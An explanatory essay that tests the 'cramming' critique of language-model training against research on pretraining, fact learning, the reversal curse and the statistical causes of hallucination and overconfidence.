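# Does pretraining on huge text collections with light reinforcement make language models brittle and overconfident? The "cramming" critique

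## What does the cramming critique claim?

The cramming critique is an objection to how developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust its behaviour with a much smaller amount of further training. According to the critique, the resulting model is like a student who crammed for an exam, who recalls a lot but tends to bluff and falters under questioning. The name comes from a sentence in *Raise a child, not a god*, Anna Mae Yu Lamentillo's Manila Bulletin column of 26 September 2025: "Giant pretraining plus a sprinkle of reinforcement is cramming, not education." "Reinforcement" here means reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely.

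This is an opinion column, and is labeled as one on Lamentillo's own site. She reports no experiments, cites no studies and names no particular model, so the column gives no evidence for its diagnosis. Its claims are still worth examining separately, because it combines several complaints that researchers study, some of them quite precisely, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

### The charges and the remedies

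Lamentillo argues that AI companies produce "adult" systems that are trained on huge amounts of text and score well on benchmarks, and then "act shocked when they hallucinate, bluff, or break under pressure". She attributes these failures to how the systems are trained. Children try things, make mistakes and are guided by the people around them, she says, whereas a model learns from a fixed collection of text.

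Her main remedy is a staged syllabus in which tasks grow harder, the model must pass explicit competence checkpoints, and it gets deliberate practice on the kinds of problem where it fails. It would have to show its work and state its uncertainty, with calibration and honesty as "core subjects, not electives." This is close to a proposal that some researchers call "model raising." She also wants models to work with calculators, search engines, code and simulated laboratories. Experts would teach them through targeted lessons, counterexamples and commentary, instead of the thumbs-up ratings that companies gather from crowds. She suggests that the best data might be a short run of well-chosen problems with notes from someone who understands the field.

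The remaining proposals concern how models are tested, released and overseen: adversarial testing, incident reports, kill switches, staged deployment, and licences that widen only after independent exams, as they do for pilots and physicians. These proposals don't depend on the cramming diagnosis, since one could want them even for a very well-trained model. Evidence about training will therefore do little to support or undermine them.

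In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published three weeks before Lamentillo's column, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech had already likened language models to students who guess at hard exam questions. Lamentillo blames how the models are trained, but Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how they are scored. Even a student who has studied properly will guess on a test that gives nothing for a blank and takes nothing off for a wrong answer. They also attribute some of the problem to statistical causes that no training method entirely avoids.

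### Turing's child machine

Lamentillo credits her alternative to the British mathematician Alan Turing. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers alone. In the last section, he considers how to build a machine that plays it well. Turing guessed that such a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method.

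Turing's faster method was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He distinguished a mind's initial state, its education, and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He thought teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect to find a good child machine on the first try, so the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter can trace the cause of a weakness and choose a change to fix it.

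Turing's view of reward and punishment was close to what researchers now call reinforcement learning. He wanted the machine built so that whatever came shortly before a punishment became less likely to happen again, and whatever came shortly before a reward became more likely. But he thought this could only be part of the teaching, because without another channel the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. For example, picking out a birthday from 365 dates takes about 8.5 bits, so a pupil who hears only "yes" or "no" needs nine well-chosen questions, or as many as 364 if it can only guess one date at a time. A single written sentence can give the date at once. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders, alongside the rewards and punishments.

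He also recommended a random element. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and a systematic search can spend a long time on a stretch that contains no solutions. Since many behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher, random trial seemed better to him.

The column follows Turing on the modest starting point, the guidance and the luck. Its preference for expert commentary over crowd ratings also fits his approach, because commentary carries far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lamentillo adds the graded syllabus, the checkpoints and the lessons in honesty. Turing wrote only of "an appropriate course of education" and left its order open. He was unsure whether to begin with chess or spoken English, and suggested trying both.

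Turing also did not promise that a taught machine would be dependable. He wrote that "processes that are learnt do not produce a hundred per cent. certainty of result," and he expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. A present-day language model starts out as a network of random numbers with rather little built-in mechanism, so it already fits Turing's description of a child machine. The dispute is over how to train it.

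Some researchers distrust the schooling metaphor altogether. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also appeals to Turing's idea of a machine that learns from experience, but his verdict is harsher than the column's. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from the same month, that language models mimic people and never find out what follows from their own actions. Formal schooling "is the exception" in nature, he said, and a poor basis for theories of learning. If he is right, a better syllabus would not fix the basic mistake. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, objects for a different reason. In remarks that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, he hesitates to take inspiration from brains at all, because "we're not actually running that process". Neither objection settles whether teaching in stages would help a language model, which would have to be tested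 by experiment.

### How developers make a present-day model

The question "When was this person born?" is a useful example to follow through the whole of training. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and requested an answer only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

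Pretraining comes first. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that really came next. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

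where each term is the probability that the model gave to the actual token in view of everything before it. Suppose the collection contains "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", an invented example from Kalai and colleagues, and treat the date as a single token. If the model gave that date a probability of 2%, the penalty at that point is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At 90% it is about 0.1. A false date in the collection would pull just as hard, since the formula has no term for truth.

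Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the best-documented examples of the full process because its makers released the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given the birthday question, it may continue with a date or just as well with four more questions, as if the page were a quiz.

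Next comes mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses smaller amounts of selected or more specialised data. For Olmo 3 this meant 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining mix. Ettinger and colleagues filled it with some of their best pretraining text, maths and code problems and general-knowledge questions with answers, and they deliberately added instructions and samples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the ground for later. The rule is still next-token prediction. But facts of the birthday kind can now turn up as a question followed by its answer. (Another short stage then trains the model on long documents.)

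Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example prompts, pair them with the answers the model should give, and train the model on those answers. The model learns from them what a reply looks like. If the example answers to birthday questions nearly always contain a date and hardly ever "I don't know", the model learns to answer such questions with a date.

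Learning from human preferences relies on comparisons between answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the classic recipe, in which people rank answers and developers use thousands of these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, within limits that stop it from losing its command of language. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that the Olmo 3 developers used, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For the birthday question, a judge has to choose between "15 June" and "I don't know", and one who doesn't look up the date can go only by how the answers read.

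Learning from checkable answers replaces the judge with a program, such as one that runs code or compares an answer with the correct one. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook on this kind of training, that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and checkable rewards teach judgment. A program that checks birthdays for an exact match would give one point for the right date and zero for anything else. Under this rule, called binary grading, a wrong guess of "1 January" scores the same zero as "I don't know", but a guess has some chance of earning the point.

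Developers combine these methods in different ways. According to tw93's *LLM Training Demystified*, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through four rounds after pretraining: a little supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement on checkable problems, more fine-tuning on the successful answers, and a last round for helpfulness and safety. Success in checkable subjects also doesn't guarantee general knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues report that the later Olmo 3.1 Think model scores 96.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 49.2 for the older OLMo 2. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things, the newer model scores 30.9 and the older one 37.2.

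The word "cramming" fits this process a little awkwardly. A crammer studies too late and too briefly, but pretraining is the long part. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days up to the finished base model and about 9 days of post-training, though they later ran the reinforcement for 21 more days. The material also has some order, since they describe their sequence of datasets as a "data curriculum" whose later parts concentrate on skills such as maths and reasoning. A narrower version of the complaint still holds, because within the main stage developers ordinarily shuffle the text, and the model does not have to show that it has mastered easy material before it meets harder material.

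### Hallucination, bluffing, calibration and brittleness

The column uses its three verbs loosely. Testing them needs tighter definitions.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact, so the wrong birthdays count but a spelling mistake doesn't. The statement doesn't have to be about the outside world. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the word in the prompt has only one.

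Bluffing means giving a specific answer when the model's own uncertainty would call for "I don't know", whether or not the answer is true. The word doesn't imply intent here. Hallucination requires a false answer, so a model that guesses a birthday and happens to be right has bluffed without hallucinating. A model may also hallucinate without bluffing, by repeating a false date with high and steady probability because it appears on a hundred web pages. A model that gives three different dates in three attempts seems to be doing both. Instead of bluffing, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer, or give a vaguer answer that it can support, such as "sometime in autumn".

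Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers that a model holds at 70%, 70% should be right, and likewise at every other level:

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

A model's confidence may be a figure it states in words or one that researchers compute from its token probabilities, and the two can differ. A model that gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 points. Good calibration is different from knowledge. A model with no information about someone's birthday could give every date a probability of 1 in 365 and be perfectly calibrated, but if it had to name a date, it would be wrong almost every time.

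A model is brittle if its behaviour changes a lot after a small change in wording, social pressure or further training. For example, a brittle model might give the right birthday, then drop it when the user replies "Are you sure?" The three dates for Kalai are not an example of brittleness. The question stayed the same, and the answers varied because models normally pick their words partly at random. "Break under pressure" could refer to any of the three triggers, and a model might withstand one but not another.

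### Five claims

With these terms in place, the part of the critique that concerns training divides into five claims.

1. **Models learn facts shallowly.** A crammer can recite a sentence and still be lost when the examiner turns it round. The equivalent for a model would be a birthday that it produces after one familiar wording and cannot produce or use after another.
2. **Fitting text produces confident falsehoods.** This puts the fault in pretraining itself. In the version that Kalai and colleagues defend, errors would appear even if every page in the collection were true.
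3. **The later stages reward bluffing.** Here the base model may be tolerably calibrated, and the damage comes afterwards, from judges and grading programs that favour a definite answer. Comparing the same model before and after post-training is the natural test.
4. **The later stages are too thin to hold.** Post-training may teach good behaviour, but so lightly that a pushy user, an odd phrasing or a little more training undoes it.
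5. **Ordered teaching would do better.** Testing this takes two models with the same data and the same computing budget, one that meets the material in a planned order and one that meets it shuffled.

The claims that post-training is too thin and that it rewards bluffing have opposite implications. If it is too thin, more of it should help, but if it rewards bluffing, more of it should make matters worse, and it is fortunate that models get only a little. The claim about ordered teaching is also more independent of the others than it appears in the column. Models might learn facts shallowly for reasons that reordering the material would not fix, and a model taught in an excellent order could still be graded afterward by a program that gives no credit for "I don't know".

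## Do language models learn facts the way a crammer does?

Cramming closely resembles what psychologists call massed study, in which a learner goes over the same material several times in a row. In spaced study, time or other work comes between the repetitions. In a typical experiment, people study word pairs, study them again after a gap, and take a test after a further delay. The experimenter varies the gap while keeping the amount of study the same.

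People usually remember more when they space out their study sessions than when they cram. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) pooled 839 measurements from 317 experiments, and reported in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* that the best gap between sessions grows with the delay before the test. Someone who wants to remember a list for a year should therefore leave longer between sessions than someone with a test in a few days. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) note that many studies found worse recall with no gap than with a brief one, but that only about a dozen of the studies in the earlier review tested delays of a day or more. There is therefore the least evidence about the delays that matter most to students.

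Mixing different kinds of material seems to help too. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007) taught students to calculate the volumes of unusual solids. Students who practised all the kinds mixed together did worse during practice than those who practised one kind at a time, but better on a test a week later. Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork (2008) showed people paintings by a dozen artists, some grouped by artist and some interleaved, and then asked which of the artists had painted pictures they hadn't seen before. Most people did better on the interleaved artists, yet most believed that grouping had worked at least as well.

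A crammer in this sense studies in one block, performs well at once, forgets soon and comes away overconfident.

### The timetable of pretraining

For common facts, pretraining is closer to spaced, mixed practice than to cramming. Developers shuffle the text and remove many of the duplicates, so a model doesn't train on everything about Paris before moving on to photosynthesis. A fact that appears 10,000 times in a collection of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of the Olmo 3 mix, comes up on average once every 590 million tokens. That leaves several thousand books' worth of other text between appearances, and the fact is usually worded differently each time.

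A fact that appears once gets no practice at all. (Kalai and colleagues give such one-off facts a large part in their explanation of hallucination.)

This comparison is an inference from how developers arrange the training data. The psychologists tested people, and a study schedule that helps students might not help a network.

### How facts fade and return

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked how a model learned individual facts. The researchers continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an ancestor of Olmo 3, on their usual pretraining data, but added 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. A third of the passages appeared ten times word for word, a third ten times in different paraphrases, and a third only once. The repeats came 100 training updates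 apart. After each update, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right ending of each test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from a passage, some reworded it, and some required combining several of its statements.

The probability jumped right after each encounter and then sank again. With enough encounters the gains built up faster than they faded. Chang and colleagues measured the fading by the share of the gain that remained:

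R(t) = (gain left t updates after the last peak) ÷ (gain at that peak)

where the gain is the rise in log probability since before the model first met the passage. R fell along a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of t. For a version with 7 billion parameters that had already read 500 billion tokens, word-for-word repeats lost about 25 percentage points of the gain each time t grew tenfold, and paraphrased passages lost about 21. (This takes the logarithm to base 10, which the paper doesn't state but which fits its other figures.)

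Knowledge of a fact can accumulate only if the fact reappears before the gain from the last exposure has faded to nothing, however long pretraining continues. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows this the learnability threshold. Their fitted lines for the larger model reach zero gain after about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion further tokens, depending on the test and the stage of training. These are long extrapolations, because the researchers measured the fading over only about 6 billion tokens, and they warn that the threshold probably differs between kinds of fact.

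Pretraining may space out repetitions of a fact as a good student would without getting the same benefit. For people, a gap between sessions can improve later recall. In the process that Chang and colleagues describe, a gap only hurts, because the gain from seeing a fact fades until the next encounter. They didn't vary the 100-update interval, so they haven't ruled out a benefit from spacing, but nothing in their account predicts one.

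The comparison between repeats and paraphrases looks more like cramming. Word-for-word repetition raised the probability more than paraphrasing did at first, but the gain faded faster, and by the end the two groups were about level. The result is modest, though, and the difference in fading nearly disappeared when the researchers used training batches one-sixteenth the size.

Their experiment also bears on the idea of schooling a model in stages, because more training didn't help the model learn new facts faster. A version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each encounter with a new fact than one trained on about 170 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model did gain more per encounter than a 1-billion-parameter one.

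### Reciting a fact without being able to use it

Chang and colleagues measured probabilities, but a model can give a memorised sentence a very high probability without being able to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed how large this gap can be. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small model on these biographies alone, going over the set 540 times, until it could reproduce nearly every detail. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it with questions about the other half.

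The model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. It had memorised these people's biographies as thoroughly as the others and had learned from fine-tuning what an answer looks like, but it couldn't combine the two to answer questions about them. A model more than five times the size, trained for 1,350 passes over the data, also failed.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. A classifier could recover the employer's name only about 2% of the time before the sentence about the employer, but almost always just before the name itself. The model had tied the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and the university, instead of to the person. A question that supplies only the person's name leaves out those details. Birthdays did somewhat better, at 33%, because the birth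 date always came right after the person's name in these biographies.

Accuracy on the same kind of test rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. When only the wording differed, accuracy reached just 41%. With both kinds of variation, the classifiers could read all six facts from the model's state as soon as it had processed the name. Including varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one.

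Training on the same unchanged text 540 times is a nearly pure case of cramming, and the model failed as a crammer would. In real pretraining data, a famous person's details appear in many different orders across obituaries, quizzes and encyclopaedias. The data may be closer to the 540 repetitions for someone with a single web page that many other sites have copied. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model rewrite rare but important text before pretraining, which would improve the training material without changing the order of training.

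When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half of the people, even with only one biography each. It learned first from the questions and only later connected that knowledge to the biographies. They compare this to students preparing from past exam papers and call it abnormal, but it worked far better than reading first and practising questions afterwards. Olmo 3's mid-training partly follows this approach by including general-knowledge questions and answers.

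### The moment when knowledge appears

Allen-Zhu and Li examined models after training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the invented biographies to follow learning during training. Their standard setup used a model with 8 layers and 44 million parameters and a population of 64,000 people. Each time a person came up, a program wrote a new biography with the facts in random order, choosing from 20 possible sentences for each fact. The researchers kept five more sentences per fact for testing, with a different selection for each person, so the model couldn't score well by remembering a sentence it had seen. They also confirmed the earlier finding about variety, as shuffling the order of the facts was crucial and some variation in wording was also necessary.

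The researchers measured knowledge by the model's loss on the words that state a fact, and compared it with the lowest possible loss for a model that has learned nothing about individuals. For example, each person in their data had studied one of 100 subjects. A model that has learned the list of subjects but nothing about the person should give each subject a probability of 1%, for a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A lower loss means the model has learned something about particular people.

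The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned which subjects, cities and companies exist and how common they are. Its performance then stayed for a long time at the level it could reach without knowing facts about any particular person. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. After the plateau, the model began to connect people with their facts. The pattern also held for larger models of up to 400 million parameters, for other training settings, and for a network that passes information along the text in a different way.

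#### Building the means of recall

Zucchet and colleagues think the model builds its mechanism for recalling facts during the plateau. Attention lets a language model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Previous researchers had worked out roughly how a trained model uses it to retrieve a fact. Attention in early layers combines the parts of a name into one representation. Feed-forward layers act as a store that returns facts for that name, and attention in later layers picks out the one needed to complete the sentence. Until the later attention works, the correction from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name, so the model stores facts slowly.

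To test this explanation, they saved snapshots of one model during training, then restarted training from the original random parameters while forcing the new model to use the attention patterns from a snapshot. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than the untrained ones, apparently because the model at that stage attended to words such as "born in" and neglected the name. This is good evidence that attention delays learning, but the evidence about which attention patterns matter is correlational.

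Even a student who crams starts with a memory that works, whereas a language model has to learn how to store and retrieve facts from the same text that contains them. In slides about their work, Zucchet and colleagues conclude that a model forgets the data it sees during the plateau early in training. This suggests leaving the facts one most wants it to keep until later.

#### Fewer people first

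The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the training data far more often than others, because the model could develop its recall mechanism on the frequent ones. Too much imbalance hurt performance, probably because the model overfitted to those people, and the rare people still took a long time to learn. So Zucchet and colleagues tried a warm-up, training the model on a subset of people first and then on everyone.

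With 128,000 people, the warm-up produced 94.92% accuracy. A comparison model trained throughout on a fixed group of 83,000 learned that group almost perfectly, but this amounts to only 63.26% of all 128,000. The warm-up's advantage therefore didn't come simply from having fewer people to learn.

This result supports the column's view that order matters, on a task where the reason is clear. The model saw less variety at first and more later, but the later biographies were no harder than the earlier ones, so the result doesn't support going from easy to hard. The paper describes the result as preliminary and specific to the task, and most of its experiments were run only once per setting. Showing that ordering helps in full-scale pretraining, where a model learns thousands of skills at once, would take separate evidence.

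#### Confident answers about strangers

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. On the plateau, it spread its probability for these new people over the possible answers. Once it began to learn facts about the people in its training data, its loss on the new people rose above the know-nothing level. In the example of the 100 subjects, if the model gives 60% to one wrong subject and divides the rest evenly, the right subject gets about 0.4%. The penalty is then 5.5, compared with 4.6 when the model spreads its probability evenly over all 100.

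So the model became overconfident at the same time as it gained knowledge. Kornell and Bjork's learners were also wrongly confident, but they misjudged a method of study, whereas the model gave definite answers about people who were not in its training data. The experiment had no post-training, so no rater or grading program had rewarded such answers. At least in this small setting, fitting text was enough to produce overconfidence.

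On average, the model was still less confident about people absent from its training data than about people in it. Its probabilities therefore gave a usable signal of when it lacked the facts, which a later stage of training could either bring out or suppress.

#### Adding new people later

In the experiment most like last-minute study, Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred updates, the model did much worse on the people it already knew but had learned very little about the new ones. The damage was worse when there were more new people. With longer fine-tuning, the model did learn about them. It still got some of the old facts right.

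Replaying biographies of the original people alongside the new ones helped the model recover, but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns barely changed, so the mechanism for recalling facts was still intact. More likely, new associations had overwritten the old ones where they were stored. A tiny network with no attention, trained only to match keys with values, showed the same behaviour.

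The sudden loss looks much more severe than the gradual loss that Chang and colleagues saw. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the difference to a sharper change in the training data. Chang and colleagues had added a few new passages to the usual mix, while fine-tuning replaced the mix.

Fine-tuning worked much better on people already in the training data than on new ones. In another experiment, 120,000 of 128,000 people appeared only rarely in the training data, and the model got about half of their facts right. Fine-tuning on these people raised its accuracy to nearly 70% without the sudden damage.

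Networks and students thus both seem to struggle with material taught in blocks, although the problem is far more severe for networks. Teaching a network one subject at a time would risk erasing what it learned about the first. Lamentillo's staged teaching would therefore need to keep revisiting old lessons, which shuffled pretraining already does for common facts.

### Facts learned in one direction

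In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, could learn a fact in one direction and use it in the other. They fine-tuned it on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. In some sets of facts the name always came before the description, and in others it always came after.

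When asked in the direction it had learned, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. In the other direction it scored 0.1% and 0%, and it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help. Paraphrases didn't help either, because they changed the wording but kept the order of name and description. Varied examples of a fact need to include the direction in which someone will later ask about it.

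In "The Reversal Curse," GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what was in GPT-4's training data, and the company might have trained it to hold back personal information. Base models from Meta's Llama family, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

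More text alone doesn't remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute its persistence to Zipf's law, under which a few things appear very often and most appear rarely, so most facts are mentioned too rarely to appear in both orders. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact, and the models answered reversed questions far better.

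Two papers from 2026 help explain why models trained on a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* proves, for a simplified model, that training in one direction leaves the part of the network that would hold the reverse fact at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* tested models on a controlled set of relations and found that they understood inverse relations. The failures came from reading left to right, and training on both orders made accuracy almost equal in the two directions.

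Even a model that passes the reversed test may not have learned the fact as a person would. Training models to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence largely removes the reversal curse. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that the forward and reverse versions of a fact remained far apart in such models' internal representations. The models seem to have stored two entries rather than a single fact that works both ways. The method also depends on which words are hidden, since models of one type scored zero on the reversed questions when training never hid the item that came first in the sentence.

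A model that can't answer a reversed question hasn't necessarily failed to learn the fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always give a valid question. For example, knowing that Mia lives in Paris isn't enough to answer "Who lives in Paris?", because many other people live there too.

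The charge of shallow learning is most convincing for valid reversals, but the shallowness is in how the model stores a fact during training. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, GPT-4 reversed it without difficulty.

### Should models memorise less?

Karpathy goes further and concludes that models carry too much knowledge. In remarks quoted by Willison (2024), he compares pretraining to a closed-book exam in which the candidate must recite arbitrary passages of the internet from their first words. He thinks models are so large because training wastefully makes them memorize so much. He suggests that a small model with a "perfect training set" could reason very well, even if it did not remember all of its chemistry. But examples of good thinking are "entangled" with facts, so developers first need large models to rewrite the data into a better form.

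Karpathy says that language models memorise much better than people do, and sometimes retain a lot of detail for a long time after a single update. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from one encounter with a fact faded, but that a larger model gained more each time, so a model far larger than theirs might behave as Karpathy describes.

In contrast to Karpathy, the essayist Gwern insists in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that "memorization is critical to learning", even for abstract subjects. His evidence is about people who review material at intervals, among whom, he says, better memory appears to go with better understanding. But he also speculates in the same essay that networks could generalise more like people if developers trained them in a way that left much of the data unmemorised. Chang and colleagues cite more direct support for memorisation: a theoretical result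 by Vitaly Feldman that some of it is necessary for high performance, and studies in which larger models memorised more without generalising worse.

The dispute is partly about which knowledge a model could do without. Someone reasoning about a drug needs to know what an enzyme is but can look up the dose. The newer Olmo model is better at maths and worse at recalling obscure facts than the older one, which fits that distinction. But the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that recalling fewer facts helped, or even that it did no harm.

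A model that stored fewer facts would also have to detect when it lacked one. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers about people missing from its training data were most sensible before it had learned facts about anyone.

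## Why does learning from text produce confident false statements?

Poor storage explains why a model might get a birthday wrong after reading it, but not why it names a date for someone whose birthday it never read. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to such guesses even if every page in the collection is true. Their argument assumes nothing about how the model stores facts.

The claim that learning from text produces false statements applies to models that fit the text well but imperfectly. Some other models never make a false statement. One that replies "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, and neither is one that recites random pages from an error-free collection. But both are bad at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text that isn't in the collection. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would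 also make no errors, but it would need an impossible amount of training data.

### Checking an answer and producing one

Kalai and colleagues begin with a task they call Is-It-Valid, which is easier than writing. They divide a set of plausible statements into valid statements and errors. The test-taker sees one statement at a time and labels it valid or invalid. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, which they assume contains only valid statements. The other half are errors, each equally likely to be chosen.

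A language model can take this test without any extra training, because it already gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. (If a model produced nothing but errors and chose evenly among them, each would have a probability of exactly 1/|E|.) The model's score on this test then limits how well it can write:

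err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the fraction of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the difference between two probabilities: that the model generates a statement above the cut-off, and that the training source does.

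The proof considers two kinds of mistake on the test. In the first, the model accepts an error as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of generating errors as to its rate of mistakes on the test.

In the second, the model rejects valid statements. If δ is small, the model assigns the statements it rejects about as much total probability as the training source does. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together get at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability on rejected statements must go to errors.

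Suppose, for example, that a person's birthday never appears in a model's training data, though the source of that data would always give the right date. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so both of the probabilities that δ compares are zero, and δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's true error rate of 364/365.

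### Why training shrinks the miscalibration term

Pretraining reduces the loss, which is the average penalty for giving the actual text a low probability. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probability of every statement above the cut-off by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the loss responds to s at the rate

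dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A)

where A is the set of statements above the cut-off, p̂(A) is the model's probability of generating one, and p(A) is the training source's. The size of this difference is δ.

Suppose a model generates such statements 30% of the time while the source produces them 20% of the time. Simply reducing their probability would then lower the model's loss. This adjustment stops helping only when the two rates match. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training finds it, which is plausible for a large network.

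A small δ is a weak kind of calibration, because it compares the model with the source at a single cut-off.

A large δ doesn't by itself prevent errors. If the model in the birthday example put 60% of its probability on one wrong date and spread the rest evenly, δ would be 0.6 and the bound would fall to 40%, but the model's true error rate would rise to 99.9%. Miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate that the bound guarantees, but only some kinds of miscalibration, such as abstaining, reduce actual errors.

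Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting the probabilities of text, by whatever method, so their argument also doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time. A popular explanation of hallucination is that a model starts a sentence such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then has no good way to finish it. They reply that people also produce one word at a time.

### Facts that follow no pattern

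How much a model errs therefore depends on how hard the validity test is. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to reject "Greatings" without having seen that mistake. Kalai and colleagues explain in a summary for general readers that spelling errors disappear as models grow, but that a model still can't predict a pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern.

To estimate how often such facts cause trouble, they use a method that Alan Turing devised for a different problem. The method uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

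For a language model, the equivalent is the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, which chance picks independently of all the others, and that there is only one way to write it. Then, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

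where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The third term allows for luck in which examples end up in the training data.

Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a δ of zero. The second term is then about 0.005, and the rest depends on N:

| Birthday statements in training (N) | Allowance for luck | Lowest possible error rate |
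|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | no guarantee |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 8% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19% |

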